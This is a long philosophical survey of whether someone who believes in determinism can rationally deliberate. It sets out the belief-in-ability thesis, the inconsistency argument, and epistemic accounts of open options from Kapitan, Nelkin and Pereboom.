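# Whether an agent that believes itself deterministic can still deliberate

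## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails its state at every other time. To deliberate is to work out which of several options to take. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether someone who accepts determinism can deliberate without contradicting herself. The dispute is part of the larger debate over free will, but it concerns only what a person can consistently believe while deliberating, and it arises whether or not determinism is true.

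Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, describes choosing his clothes one morning. He considered the weather, his plans for the day, whom he might see and what looked best, and then settled on an outfit, all while believing that conditions beyond his control causally determined what he would do. Suppose he was deciding between a blue shirt and a white one. On his view, the past and the laws of nature had already ruled out one of them. Yet because he weighed them against each other, he seems to believe that he can choose either shirt, which contradicts his belief that one was ruled out. Peter van Inwagen makes a well-known version of this charge in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), arguing that anyone who deliberates between two acts shows by his behaviour that he believes he can do each of them.

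The contradiction is less direct than it looks. Caruso believed that there was one shirt he could not wear, but he did not know which, so he did not believe this of the white shirt in particular. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, makes the general point that a determinist assumes something has already determined whatever he will do, but need not believe this about any particular act. To show that he is inconsistent, a critic has to show that deliberating requires him to believe of every option that nothing has yet settled whether he will take it. Much of the dispute is about whether deliberators have this belief, which would contradict determinism.

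### Deciding and predicting

Cohen, in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, follows van Inwagen in stating determinism as a claim about entailment. Let H be a proposition describing the whole state of the world at some time, and L the laws of nature. If determinism is true, H and L together entail every proposition that describes the whole state of the world at any other time. This does not mean that anyone can work out what H and L entail. A determinist in front of his wardrobe knows neither H nor the whole of L, so he ordinarily does not know which shirt they entail he will choose.

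Physicists have not settled whether determinism is true. Pereboom, in *Free Will*, notes that some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic and others are not. He adds that chance among particles might almost disappear at the level of neurons. A person whose past made each of her actions 99.9 per cent probable would, in practice, be in nearly the same situation as someone whose past made each action certain.

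Caruso adopts the definition of deliberation in Pereboom's *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014). On this definition, a person deliberates if and only if she is engaged in an active mental process that aims at figuring out which of several mutually incompatible things to do. She may weigh reasons, but she need not. Richard Taylor had already stressed in 1966 that the process aims at a decision to act and not merely at a belief about what one is going to do. Cohen adds that we deliberate so that our deliberating will help explain what we then do, but we don't predict for that purpose.

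Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, distinguishes three questions that a person can ask about her own conduct. "Shall I go or stay?" calls for a decision. "Should I go or stay?" and "Will I go or stay?" call for beliefs, about what she has reason to do and about what is going to happen. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, uses the stock character Professor Procrastinate as her example of an unhappy case. He has strong reason to write a review but, knowing his habits, predicts that he will not write it. He can therefore answer "should I?" with yes and "will I?" with no without having made a decision. Chevarie-Cossette mentions a chess novice whose teacher has told him to castle. The novice knows that he will castle, but he wants to see why it is a good move before he decides on it. In some dilemmas, the reasons on the two sides cannot be weighed against each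 other, and the person must still decide after theorising can help her no further.

Determinists face a difficulty only when they ask "shall I?", that is, when they are deciding what to do. People can wonder how long the train from Geneva to Venice takes while believing that there is just one correct answer, and a determinist can wonder in the same way what he will do next.

On Cohen's account, deliberating rationally between two acts also requires having no inconsistent beliefs that bear on that deliberation. His example is Billy, who knows that he cannot fly to Mars. If Billy deliberated about whether to fly there, he would presumably commit himself to the belief that he can, or at least that he might be able to, which would conflict with what he knows. Most writers understand consistency as a weaker requirement than truth. Chevarie-Cossette gives the example of the ancient physician Galen,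 who could deliberate perfectly rationally about whether to bleed a patient even though he falsely believed that bloodletting could help.

### Three senses of "can"

Whether Caruso's two beliefs conflict depends on what "can" means in each. In Kapitan's own example, a man out walking comes to a fork and stops to think. When a companion asks whether he can take either path, he says he certainly can, depending on which one he chooses. He adds that he can't yet tell which he will take. He knows of nothing that will cause him to take one of them, and as far as he can tell, it is entirely up to him.

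Suppose now that determinism is true and that the hiker goes left. Could he have gone right?

In the conditional sense he could. An agent can do an act, in this sense, if he would do it were he to choose to. The right-hand path was clear and his legs were sound, so if he had chosen it he would have walked down it. (Philosophers have long argued over whether this is enough for a real ability.)

It was also epistemically possible for him to go right while he stood there undecided, because nothing he was certain of or treating as settled ruled it out.

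In the metaphysical sense, he could not. An option is metaphysically open if it is possible given the actual past and the actual laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together entailed that he would go left.

Kapitan explains both the epistemic and metaphysical senses in terms of contingency relative to a set of conditions S. A proposition is contingent relative to S if neither it nor its negation follows from S. The proposition that the hiker will go right is contingent relative to what he believes as he stands at the fork. If determinism is true, it is not contingent relative to the laws and every condition that has obtained up to that moment. The determinist can therefore say without contradiction that going right was open relative to the hiker's beliefs but closed relative to the past and the laws. The conditional sense does not fit this scheme, because applying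 it requires considering what the hiker would do if he chose differently.

The conditional and epistemic senses are easy to confuse because they tend to agree in ordinary choices, but they can differ. If a fallen tree blocks the right-hand path around the first bend and the hiker doesn't suspect it, going right is epistemically open to him, but he would fail if he chose it. Kapitan gives the opposite case. Nadia, in an ice-cream shop, would eat chocolate if she chose to, but she dislikes the taste, expects it to give her a rash, and believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it, so she no longer regards it as an option.

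The hiker ends by saying that he is free to choose either path. Taylor, van Inwagen and others would take him to mean "free" in the metaphysical sense, a reading Kapitan calls the Standard Interpretation. Kapitan himself takes the sense to be epistemic, citing the words "as far as I can tell". The dialogue is weak evidence, since Kapitan wrote the hiker's lines. He admits that the issue is largely empirical and argues from how well each reading explains when people deliberate and when they do not.

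### Who holds what

Deliberation-compatibilism is the view that an agent can deliberate rationally while believing that factors beyond her control causally determine her actions. Deliberation-incompatibilism is the view that she cannot.

The earliest incompatibilist is Alexander of Aphrodisias, the ancient commentator on Aristotle. Those from the twentieth century include Taylor, Carl Ginet, Hector-Neri Castañeda, Nicholas Denyer and van Inwagen, and E. J. Coffman and Ted Warfield, John Searle and Cohen have joined them since. Many readers add Immanuel Kant, who wrote that a rational being must regard its own will as free, but scholars dispute whether he meant that such a being must believe its choices undetermined. The compatibilists are Daniel Dennett, Bruce Waller, Kapitan, Philip Pettit, Dana Nelkin, Karen Nielsen, Pereboom and Caruso. Chevarie-Cossette also counts Randolph Clarke as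 a compatibilist, although according to Cohen, Clarke proposed his version of the view without endorsing it.

As *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* observes, nearly everyone in the free will debate accepts that rational deliberation presupposes some belief in freedom. They disagree about what that belief must be. Taylor and Ginet think it is a belief in a freedom that determinism would rule out, while Dennett and Kapitan think epistemic openness is enough.

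Consistency may also not be enough. Levy (2006), in *Determinist deliberations*, argues that compatibilists must also show that a believer in determinism can deliberate without great psychological strain. He thinks earlier compatibilist arguments fail to show this, and offers his own argument to do so. *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) rates Pereboom's more recent defence the most sophisticated so far, but argues that it cannot explain why deliberation is irrational in some situations and acceptable in others.

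### From determinists to leeway sceptics

Chevarie-Cossette thinks that both camps have been arguing about the wrong person. His correction depends on the notion of leeway, by which he means the ability and the opportunity to choose among real alternatives. A good many philosophers believe that determinism leaves leeway intact: even if the past causally determined that an agent would act as she did, she may still have been able to refrain. (This is a view about what agents can do. Deliberation-compatibilism is a view about what they can consistently believe, and a philosopher may hold either without the other.)

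A determinist of this kind, choosing between the two shirts, thinks that the past has settled which one he will wear and that he can choose either. These beliefs are consistent with treating both shirts as options. He may be wrong about what determinism allows, but if his mistake is reasonable, like Galen's, it does not make his deliberation irrational. So if the question is whether determinists can deliberate rationally, the answer is clearly yes, but it tells us very little.

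The hard case is the leeway sceptic, who believes that no one ever has leeway. She cannot reply that she can choose either shirt, because she denies that she can.

She need not be a determinist, either. Pereboom notes that most present-day sceptics about free will decline to say whether determinism is true, and hold that we lack the disputed kind of free will either way. Chevarie-Cossette counts some philosophers who believe in free will as leeway sceptics, because they think free will does not need leeway and so are content to give it up.

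Cohen and Pereboom reach the hard case differently. According to Chevarie-Cossette, Pereboom assumes that if determinism is true, no one has leeway, the ability to do otherwise. Cohen states the same assumption openly. He also builds it into his notion of a rational agent by stipulating that such an agent has no false belief about whether determinism is compatible with leeway. His reason is that without the assumption, it becomes extremely difficult to argue for deliberation-incompatibilism. Many of his opponents grant the assumption anyway.

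Chevarie-Cossette calls these assumptions mistaken and unnecessary. "Mistaken" seems harsh, since Cohen explicitly stipulates them and allows that other good notions of rational deliberation do without them. "Unnecessary" is fair. Anyone who thinks that determinism leaves leeway intact can reject Cohen's argument at the start, but still has to say whether someone who disagrees, and believes she has only one real option, can deliberate about what to wear.

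### Three complaints against her

Some critics say that such an agent does not deliberate at all. Pećnjak and Anić (2026) defend the most sweeping version of this view in *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*. They say that deliberation is something we undertake rather than undergo, and that the agent must initiate and control it. They argue that if determinism is true, earlier states of the world and the laws of nature fix every step of every train of thought, so nobody initiates or controls one, and nobody deliberates. Their argument depends on whether determinism is true, not on whether the agent believes it, so they allow that a convinced determinist can deliberate like anyone else if the world is undetermined in the right way. The weak point is the step from "earlier states fixed my thinking" to "I did not control it". Pereboom also defines deliberation as an active process but sees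 no conflict with determinism, so calling deliberation "active" does not establish a conflict unless the word already means "undetermined".

Other critics call deliberation pointless for such an agent, because thinking it over can make no difference if the past has already settled what she will do. This objection depends on what she believes about the effects of her thinking, and it is separate from the charge that deliberating is irrational. Chevarie-Cossette illustrates the difference with an eccentric dean who promises a philosopher a job on condition that she first deliberates about whether to accept it, though he has not yet offered it. Deliberating would be very useful to her, but there would still be something irrational about it.

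The remaining complaint, which has produced most of the literature, is that she deliberates irrationally. Van Inwagen thinks that people who reject free will still deliberate constantly, and that they contradict their own theory each time. Caruso replies that he is more certain of having deliberated rationally that morning, while believing in determinism, than he could be of any philosophical argument to the contrary. He knows that his opponents will start from their argument instead and conclude that he did not deliberate rationally. His memory of the morning is good evidence that he compared some clothes and chose among them, but much poorer evidence that his beliefs were consistent, since people often fail to notice when theirs are not. Van Inwagen's charge therefore depends on its premise that nobody deliberates between two acts without believing that he can do each.

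## Why think that a deliberator must believe its options are open?

Van Inwagen's premise is that a deliberator must believe she can do each of the acts she is choosing between. Warfield and Coffman (2005) call this the belief-in-ability thesis in *Deliberation and metaphysical freedom*. Philosophers have held something like it since antiquity, although the oldest arguments are mainly about whether deliberation would be any use if everything happened by necessity.

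### From Aristotle to van Inwagen

In chapter 9 of *De Interpretatione*, Aristotle considers the view that every statement about the future, such as "there will be a sea battle tomorrow", is already true or already false. On this view, everything happens of necessity. Aristotle objects that there would then be "no need to deliberate or to take trouble" (translation from *Aristotle on Fatalism and Choice*). Aquinas connects this passage with the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle holds that people deliberate only about contingent things, which can either be or not be.

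The claim that people can deliberate only about what is contingent is too strong if taken literally. Someone can deliberate about going down a path that, unknown to him, is blocked. And if people could deliberate only about what really is contingent, the fact that they deliberate would refute determinism. To avoid such an easy refutation, Kapitan instead requires that the deliberator assume his act is contingent, whether or not it is.

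Alexander of Aphrodisias, writing against the Stoics around AD 200, developed Aristotle's objection. In a passage of *On Fate* quoted in Hildebrandt's *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022), he asks what we gain by deliberating if earlier causes fix everything we do, since we would have to do exactly what we would have done without deliberating. Yet nature, he adds, does nothing in vain. Hildebrandt finds this unconvincing, because the Stoic Chrysippus had already answered an older form of the argument. Chrysippus held that our actions are among the causes through which fate works, and presumably our deliberations are too. For example, a sick man may recover only because he decided to call the doctor.

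Elsewhere in the same work, Alexander comes closer to the modern thesis. Long, in *Alexander of Aphrodisias, De Fato 190. 26 ff*, translates a passage about someone who believes he never has the possibility of not doing what he does. Alexander argues that such a person cannot make moral judgements, or do any of the things that people reasonably do because they believe they have this possibility. Long argues that the Greek needs an extra "not" to give this sense. According to Natali, who has written on Alexander's debate with the determinists, the decisive point for Alexander is that a deliberator can choose one thing or another.

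Modern authors argue from the deliberator's own assumptions. In Taylor's version, as Kapitan reports it, when I deliberate, I assume that what I do is up to me. I could not assume this if I thought my choice would result from earlier conditions outside my control, so I must take my choice to be undetermined. Nicholas Denyer argued in 1981 that determinism makes the future fixed and necessary, whereas people deliberate only about what they take to be contingent. He went further than the others by claiming that a deliberator must assume that it is not yet true that he will do the act, and not yet true that he won't.

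Castañeda wrote in 1975 that practical thinking depends on agents presupposing that they can choose among several open courses of action. He allowed that this might be an illusion. If it is, he said, the universe is "ugly", because we must presuppose a falsehood to think about what to do. Kapitan objects that Castañeda conflates three presuppositions: that the agent can choose among open alternatives, that he is free, and that some of his acts or volitions have no cause. A determinist might accept the first but deny the last.

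Ginet argued in 1966 that a deliberator must believe his choice will be effective, and that determinism makes every choice ineffective. A determinist would then be either unable to choose or aware that he is constantly deluded. Kapitan replies that the argument depends on what "ineffective" means. If an ineffective choice is one that makes no difference to what the person does, determinists can deny that their choices are ineffective, since they count them among the causes of their acts. If it is just a choice that earlier events determined, Ginet still has to show that deliberators must believe earlier events don't determine their choices.

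Van Inwagen drew the harshest conclusion, writing that to reject free will is to condemn oneself to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency". John Searle took the same side in 2007.

### The inconsistency argument

The argument behind this conclusion can be set out in six steps.

1. Anyone who deliberates about whether to do A or B believes that she can do A and believes that she can do B. (This is the belief-in-ability thesis.)
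2. If determinism is true, she can do at most one of them.
3. A determinist who accepts step 2 therefore believes that there is one of the two acts that she cannot do.
4. So while she deliberates she believes that she can do A, that she can do B, and that there is one of them she cannot do. These beliefs cannot all be true.
5. Deliberation is rational only if the beliefs that bear on it are consistent.
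6. So a determinist who accepts step 2 cannot deliberate rationally.

Step 2 is the assumption that determinism rules out leeway. The best-known support for it is the consequence argument, which Ginet first published in 1966 and van Inwagen in 1975 (Sekatskaya and Schurz 2021). In outline, the argument is that if determinism is true, everything we do follows from the distant past and the laws of nature. We have no power over either, so we have no power to do anything else.

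Step 4 is easy to misread because, as Chevarie-Cossette warns, the determinist's belief in step 3 can be confused with a more ordinary one. The determinist thinks that one of the two acts is closed to her even if she leaves the other undone. Everyone at a fork in the road believes that he cannot take both paths at once, and he can consistently believe this while believing that he can take the left path and that he can take the right.

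Kapitan describes a simpler argument that omits step 1 but does not contradict determinism. It assumes that nobody can deliberate about going left if he already believes that he will go left. Then he also can't deliberate about it if he believes that something has already determined him to go left, because he would have to conclude that he will. So a deliberator does not believe that his going left is determined. This can mean that he believes it is undetermined, or merely that he has no belief either way. The argument establishes only the second, which a determinist who doesn't know which way he will go can accept. Kapitan suspects that this ambiguity accounts for some of the appeal of the view he opposes. To get a contradiction, the critic needs step 1, the claim that deliberators have a positive belief about each option.

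The word "believes" in step 1 may also require less than it seems to. Most people have never considered what they must believe to deliberate, so Cohen takes the beliefs required for rational deliberation to be ones an agent is rationally committed to on reflection, even if she has never had them in mind. This makes the thesis easier to defend, because nobody can refute it just by reporting that she deliberated and noticed no such belief.

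### The soldier and the locked door

Taylor and van Inwagen support the thesis with examples of people who cannot deliberate. In Taylor's example, a soldier knows that his superiors enforce daily orders about bearing arms and that he has no choice but to obey. He knows that they have posted today's order, but not whether it requires him to arm himself. Taylor thinks the soldier cannot deliberate about whether to arm himself, and can only wonder what the order is or go and read it.

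The example works only if the soldier believes he cannot disobey. If he merely expected to be punished, he could weigh the punishment against his reasons for disobeying. Given that belief, the example is good evidence that not knowing what one will do is not enough to make deliberation possible, because the soldier knows no more about what he will do than any undecided person and still has nothing to decide.

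Van Inwagen's example is closer to the determinist's situation. A man in a room with two doors believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. Van Inwagen asks the reader to imagine him deliberating about which door to leave by. He can certainly deliberate about which door to try first. Nelkin, in a remark Caruso quotes, allows that the man can also deliberate about which handle to jiggle, but not about which door to open.

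The example is useful to van Inwagen because the man does not know which door is locked. Chevarie-Cossette considers the principle that a deliberator need only avoid believing, of any particular option, that she cannot take it. He finds that it handles simple cases well. For example, Cate, who sits on a film jury, cannot rationally deliberate about giving the prize to a film that she believes is ineligible. But the principle permits the man in the room to deliberate, because he does not believe of either door that it is the locked one. It permits the determinist to deliberate for the same reason. If the man is nevertheless irrational, the principle is too weak, and the determinist can no longer defend herself by saying that she does not know which of her options is closed.

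Chevarie-Cossette gives a similar example. Beau is choosing between two films when he learns that the cinema has stopped showing one of them, though not which. He carries on deliberating about which to see as if he had learnt nothing. Philosophers on both sides, including Taylor, van Inwagen, Waller, Kapitan, Clarke, Nelkin and Pereboom, agree that people in Beau's position are irrational. Chevarie-Cossette names Karen Nielsen as the one exception. Kapitan is a little less firm than this list suggests, since he mentions the possibility that deliberating about trying to leave by a door just is deliberating about leaving by it. In that case, the man in the room can deliberate.

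Suppose the usual verdict is right and the man can't deliberate about which door to leave by. The belief-in-ability thesis says this is because he does not believe that he can leave by each door, and the argument for the thesis is that this is the best explanation. But he also knows that if he chose the locked door, he would not get out, so his choice might achieve nothing. Several compatibilists think this is what prevents him from deliberating. A determinist choosing a shirt has no such worry, since she expects to wear whichever one she picks.

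The examples can't show which explanation is right, because the man and the soldier lack both beliefs. To test the explanations, we would need an example of someone who expects her choice to take effect but believes that one of her options is closed. The determinist who accepts step 2 is such a person, but whether she can deliberate rationally is the question in dispute.

### Deliberating about what one may be unable to do

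Warfield and Coffman present the thesis as a condition on all deliberation, rational or not, although Chevarie-Cossette observes that they end up discussing rational deliberation. They also exclude the weighing of reasons from deliberation, to separate it more sharply from theorising. This narrow definition helps the thesis, because people often weigh reasons for doing something they doubt they can do, and a defender can reply that these people have not yet begun to deliberate.

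According to Chevarie-Cossette, Warfield and Coffman also point out that it is hard to imagine someone deliberating rationally while believing that she lacks alternatives. This is a fair challenge, but it supports a weaker claim than theirs, because a person may have no belief either way about whether she has alternatives.

Chevarie-Cossette illustrates the difference with James, who is deciding whether to walk to work by Oxford Street or Divinity Street. James has no positive belief that either street is open today, but he has no reason to think that either is blocked, so he assumes that both are open and decides on that basis. He is perfectly rational, but the thesis implies that he is not. A defender of the thesis could insist that James does believe the streets are open, only not with certainty. That reply is reasonable for James, who is presumably quite confident, but it is less plausible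 for someone with serious doubts.

Nielsen describes such a person by imagining herself in the position of Aron Ralston, a climber whose hand was trapped under a boulder in a Utah canyon. After days of waiting for help, she concludes that she can survive only by cutting off her hand with a pocket knife. She doubts that she has the courage and resilience to do it, but it would be irrational not to consider it, since she will die otherwise.

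It is hard to deny that the climber can deliberate about this without believing that she can do it, so the belief-in-ability thesis seems false as it stands. Cohen, himself a deliberation-incompatibilist, agrees that it appears false and thinks a deliberator may need to believe only that she *might* be able to do each act. Levy attacks the thesis directly in *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, targeting van Inwagen's claim that all philosophers who have thought about deliberation accept it. Van Inwagen's wording takes no side on whether the ability in question is compatible with determinism, but Levy argues that the claim is still wrong. If he is right, the more demanding claim that deliberators must believe their options metaphysically open is wrong too.

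The example of Nielsen's climber is not enough to defend the determinist, because the climber is unsure whether she can do what she is considering, whereas a leeway sceptic is convinced that one of her options is closed. Chevarie-Cossette accepts that the climber is a good putative counterexample to the thesis, and replaces the thesis with a negative principle: to deliberate rationally between two acts, an agent must not believe that there is one she cannot do, even though she does not know which it is. James, the climber and anyone undecided about whether people have leeway satisfy it, but Beau and the leeway sceptic do not. If this principle replaces step 1, the critic no longer has to find a contradiction among the sceptic's beliefs, because the principle forbids the belief stated in step 3.

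The example would threaten the new principle only if the climber believed outright that she cannot cut off her hand. Philosophers discussed similar cases in the 1960s. G. E. M. Anscombe described a prisoner who means to resist torture although he is convinced that he cannot, and Irving Thalberg described a lifeguard who sets out to save a swimmer he believes to be dead. Following Stuart Hampshire, Chevarie-Cossette suggests that the climber is really deliberating about something she thinks she can do, such as making one small cut, though he admits that this doesn't easily fit the lifeguard. He also suggests that when so much is at stake, it may be irrational for her to believe that the act is impossible. This second reply would not help a sceptic choosing a shirt, where little is at stake. It has limits even for a climber, since someone stuck on a rock face cannot rationally assume that she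 can jump to the other side of the valley.

His remaining reply is that it may be rational for the climber to deliberate although she is irrational in deliberating. He compares her to a philosopher whom an eccentric dean rewards for deliberating about a job the dean has not offered. The comparison is unconvincing because the dean rewards the deliberation itself, whatever it leads to, while the climber is trying to find out whether to cut, and her reasons are reasons for and against cutting.

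The number of options also matters. Chevarie-Cossette allows that someone with a hundred options can be rational if she knows that exactly one is blocked but not which, though not if she knows that only one is available. He judges that a choice between two options, one of them blocked, is more like the second case. He concedes that if he is wrong, the leeway sceptic may be irrational only when she has many options.

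The concession also counts against the inconsistency argument. According to the belief-in-ability thesis, the person with one blocked option believes of each of her hundred options that she can take it, but she also believes that one of them is blocked. Her beliefs are then inconsistent in the same way as the determinist's, yet she deliberates rationally. So either deliberating does not require a belief about every option, or this kind of inconsistency does not always make deliberation irrational, and the argument fails in both cases. A critic of the leeway sceptic would do better to object that the sceptic believes too many of her options are closed.

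### Caruso's Moorean argument

Caruso offers his choice of clothes one morning as a direct proof of deliberation-compatibilism. The view is true if a person can deliberate rationally while believing in determinism, and Caruso did so that morning. He models the proof on G. E. Moore's proof of an external world, in which Moore also started from the facts he was surest of.

A critic might reply that Caruso only thinks he believes in determinism. Caruso answers that this assumes what the critic is supposed to prove, and that thinking one believes something seems to be enough for believing it. The second answer is doubtful, because a man may sincerely think he trusts his brother and yet check everything his brother tells him. But van Inwagen need not deny that determinists believe in determinism, since he attributes a further belief to them. As Levy describes the charge, determinists profess one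 belief and show by deliberating that they also hold its opposite.

This limits what Caruso's example of choosing a shirt can prove. It would be strong evidence against the claim that a believer in determinism never deliberates, but it is what van Inwagen's theory predicts. Caruso can remember weighing the weather and his plans for the day, but he can't tell from memory whether doing so committed him to believing that he could wear either shirt.

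Kapitan had already drawn a more modest conclusion from the same kind of fact. Some determinists deliberate and deny believing that anything they do is undetermined. He treats their denials as some evidence that they lack this belief, though he admits that it is notoriously difficult to establish what a person does not believe. He thinks the critics must prove their case, because one should not lightly accuse people of inconsistency. That seems a better use of the evidence than Caruso's, although critics can still argue, as Cohen does, that determinists are committed to a belief they have never noticed.

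Caruso also responds to the charge that he deliberated irrationally that morning, arguing that rational deliberation requires options to be open only in the epistemic sense.

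## Is it enough that the agent does not know what it will do?

Most compatibilists accept that deliberators think of each option as something they can do, but deny that this "can" must be metaphysical. In a passage that Caruso quotes, Pereboom suggests that it is sometimes epistemic, and that in many other cases it is not definitely either. A determinist who thinks "I can wear the white shirt" may mean only that, for all she knows, she will wear it, since she doesn't know the facts and laws she would need to predict her choice.

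Pereboom adds that a person could believe she is causally determined not to do an act and still consistently regard the act as epistemically possible. This claim is too broad. Someone convinced that the past determined her not to wear the white shirt will conclude that she won't wear it, which leaves her nothing to decide. Pereboom is right about a person who holds this belief but still takes her doubts about it seriously. He is also right about the ordinary determinist, who has no belief about which shirt she is determined to wear.

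### How the epistemic accounts developed

Dennett gave an early version of this view in 1984, using a robot called the Mark 1 Deterministic Deliberator. According to Cohen, Dennett thinks an agent has a real opportunity when it is informed about a situation whose outcome will depend on its deliberation. More than one alternative is then "possible" so far as the agent is concerned. An option can therefore be open to a robot even if the past fixes everything the robot does. But "so far as the agent is concerned" is vague, because it could refer to what the agent knows, believes or is sure of.

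Kapitan made the idea more exact two years later. He first considers treating an option as open to an agent when it is contingent relative to what the agent knows, meaning that his knowledge entails neither that he will take it nor that he won't. This condition is too weak, because a man who believes he will not fly to Copenhagen tomorrow does not deliberate about flying there. Yet he may not *know* that he won't, since an emergency could call him there. Because his belief alone keeps the option from being open to him, Kapitan turns to contingency relative to the agent's beliefs.

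However, requiring an option to be compatible with everything the agent believes would be too strict. Kapitan's example is Mr Hawkins, who decides at ten in the morning to take his son bowling at three. At 2.44, busy with work, he has forgotten this and starts deliberating about whether to play golf or take his son bowling. He has not abandoned his decision, since he will readily accept his secretary's reminder a minute later. His beliefs therefore rule out golf, although he is plainly deliberating about it. Kapitan concludes that the agent need only *presume*, as Hawkins mistakenly does, that none of his beliefs settles whether he will do the act.

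Kapitan derives a deliberator's sense of uncertainty from this presumption. Suppose the hiker at the fork presumes that no set of his beliefs settles whether he will go right. A belief that he will go right would settle it by itself. So if he is minimally rational, he presumes that he does not yet believe he will go right. By the same reasoning, he presumes that he does not yet believe he won't.

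Van Inwagen pointed out that in standard logic everything follows from an inconsistent set of beliefs, so nothing is contingent relative to such a set. An agent who is unwilling to assume that his beliefs are all consistent could then not presume that any option is open. Van Inwagen suggested restricting the principle to sets of beliefs that the agent takes to be consistent. Kapitan declined, partly because an agent can suspend judgement about whether his beliefs are consistent without thinking them inconsistent. But such an agent should also suspend judgement about whether his beliefs leave an option open, so van Inwagen's restriction seems worth having. Kapitan also doubts that everything follows from an inconsistent set, which is a better reason for declining.

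Kapitan's account permits determinists to deliberate, and he defends this result with another story about Nadia in the ice-cream shop. She has ruled out chocolate and has 32 flavours left. An astrologer has told her it is already determined that she will not choose one particular flavour of the 32, but she does not know which. If deliberators had to believe that each of their options was undetermined, Nadia could not deliberate and would have to go without ice cream. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, because she is hungry, will get whichever flavour she chooses, and will make the best choice only by thinking about it.

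He says the same is true if Nadia is a full determinist and believes it is already determined which flavour she will choose. This is a bigger step than he suggests. If she believes the astrologer, she thinks one of the 32 flavours is closed, but if she thinks determinism rules out leeway, she must count 31 as closed. A critic who cares about the number of closed options could accept his verdict on the astrologer but reject the one on determinism. Kapitan admits that intuitions clash here and that perhaps only experimental psychology could settle the matter.

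He has a better argument from the feeling of freedom. Someone choosing among an apple, an orange and a peach may say he is conscious that nothing necessitates his choice. If he means that he is free as far as he can tell, his experience can justify this, because he can notice that he is undecided. But no experience could justify the claim that nothing in the entire past necessitates his choice, even if the claim were true.

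Pettit's *Determinism with deliberation* (1989) also defends compatibilism, and Caruso lists it among the epistemic accounts. Nelkin (2004, 2011) requires deliberators to believe that they have several alternatives and that their deliberation explains which one they take. Cohen points out that if determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise, Nelkin's view is compatibilist only if these alternatives are not things the agent is able to do in that sense. He therefore takes her to mean that agents believe they might do the act and might not. On this reading, Nelkin's alternatives are epistemic like Kapitan's, and her main addition is the requirement about what deliberation explains.

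### Pereboom's condition

Caruso (2014), in his *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, explains that Pereboom revised Kapitan's and Nelkin's conditions to avoid objections to them. Pereboom had already stated a requirement about the efficacy of deliberation in 2008. His 2014 book also contains a condition on openness, which can be set out as follows. An agent deliberates rationally among several distinct acts only if, for each act:

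1. she is not certain that she will do it, and not certain that she will not; and
2. either (a) her doing it is consistent with every proposition that is settled for her in the present context, or (b) if it is inconsistent with one of these propositions, she does not believe that it is.

A proposition is *settled* for an agent if she believes it and disregards any doubt she has about it, for example so that she can deliberate. A commuter may believe that the trains are running this morning but know that there is a small chance of a strike. If she ignores that chance while deciding how to get to work, it is settled for her that the trains are running, even though she is not certain.

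Suppose a determinist is choosing between a blue shirt and a white one. It is settled for her that the day is cold, that she is meeting her sister for lunch and that determinism is true. She is not certain whether she will wear the white shirt. Her wearing it is consistent with the weather, the lunch and determinism, which does not by itself imply anything about white shirts. It is even consistent with the past having ruled out one of the two shirts, since that may be the blue one. The same is true of her wearing the blue shirt, so both options satisfy clause (a). Caruso reports that he met the condition in this way when he chose his own shirt.

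Now suppose a scientist she trusts has given her a file describing the laws of nature and the state of her brain and surroundings an hour ago. She has read it, and everything in it is settled for her. The file entails that she will wear the blue shirt, but deriving this would take her longer than a lifetime. Wearing the white shirt is now inconsistent with what is settled for her, so the white shirt no longer satisfies clause (a). She believes the file rules out one of the shirts, but she does not believe it rules out the white one, so the white shirt remains open to her only because of clause (b). The white shirt would no longer be open to her if someone finished the derivation and she accepted the result.

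Pereboom includes clause (b) because he thinks people can sometimes deliberate rationally about an act that conflicts with something they regard as settled, as long as they don't believe it conflicts. This is plausible, since nobody notices everything that follows from what they take for granted. Hawkins is a more ordinary example, but his case also shows that we need to be careful with the word "certain". If he was certain at ten o'clock that he would take his son bowling, and is still certain of it in the way people remain certain of things they aren't thinking about, the condition implies that he cannot deliberate rationally about golf. To avoid this result, Pereboom would have to count only certainties that the agent has in mind.

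Clause (a) also does not specify whether an act must be consistent with each settled proposition singly or with all of them together. Suppose it is settled for a woman that she will stay indoors if it rains, and that it will rain. Her going out is consistent with each proposition but not with both together. The condition should presumably exclude this act once she sees the conflict, so the act has to be tested against her settled propositions together. But then van Inwagen's difficulty returns, since anyone whose settled beliefs contain a hidden contradiction would fail clause (a) for every act. Clause (b) solves this problem, because a person who has not noticed the contradiction does not believe that it closes her options.

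Pereboom's largest change to Kapitan's account is to require only that the agent lack certain attitudes, whereas Kapitan requires her to presume something about her own beliefs. Kapitan included this presumption because he wanted to explain a deliberator's awareness that she has not made up her mind, which ignorance alone would not explain. Pereboom's condition is enough for deciding whether a determinist deliberates rationally, and someone who has never thought about her own beliefs can meet it.

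### Confidence and certainty

People who know their own habits are often fairly sure what they will choose. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, describes Tamsin, who is deliberating about whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Suppose she has stayed up every night this week and is 95 per cent confident that she will stay up tonight.

On Pereboom's condition, she can still deliberate rationally if she takes the remaining 5 per cent seriously. She is not certain that she will stay up, and as long as she takes that doubt seriously, it is not settled for her that she will. If she disregards the doubt, it is settled. She can then hardly fail to notice that going to bed is inconsistent with what is settled for her, so that option is no longer open in her deliberation.

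Cohen's own statement of the openness condition is stricter, because it requires that the agent not *believe* she will do either act. If being 95 per cent confident amounts to believing, Tamsin fails this test. Kapitan's account also excludes her if she is aware of the belief. Pereboom's version seems better here. Someone who wants to break a habit usually expects to keep it, and it would be strange if this expectation made deliberating about breaking it irrational.

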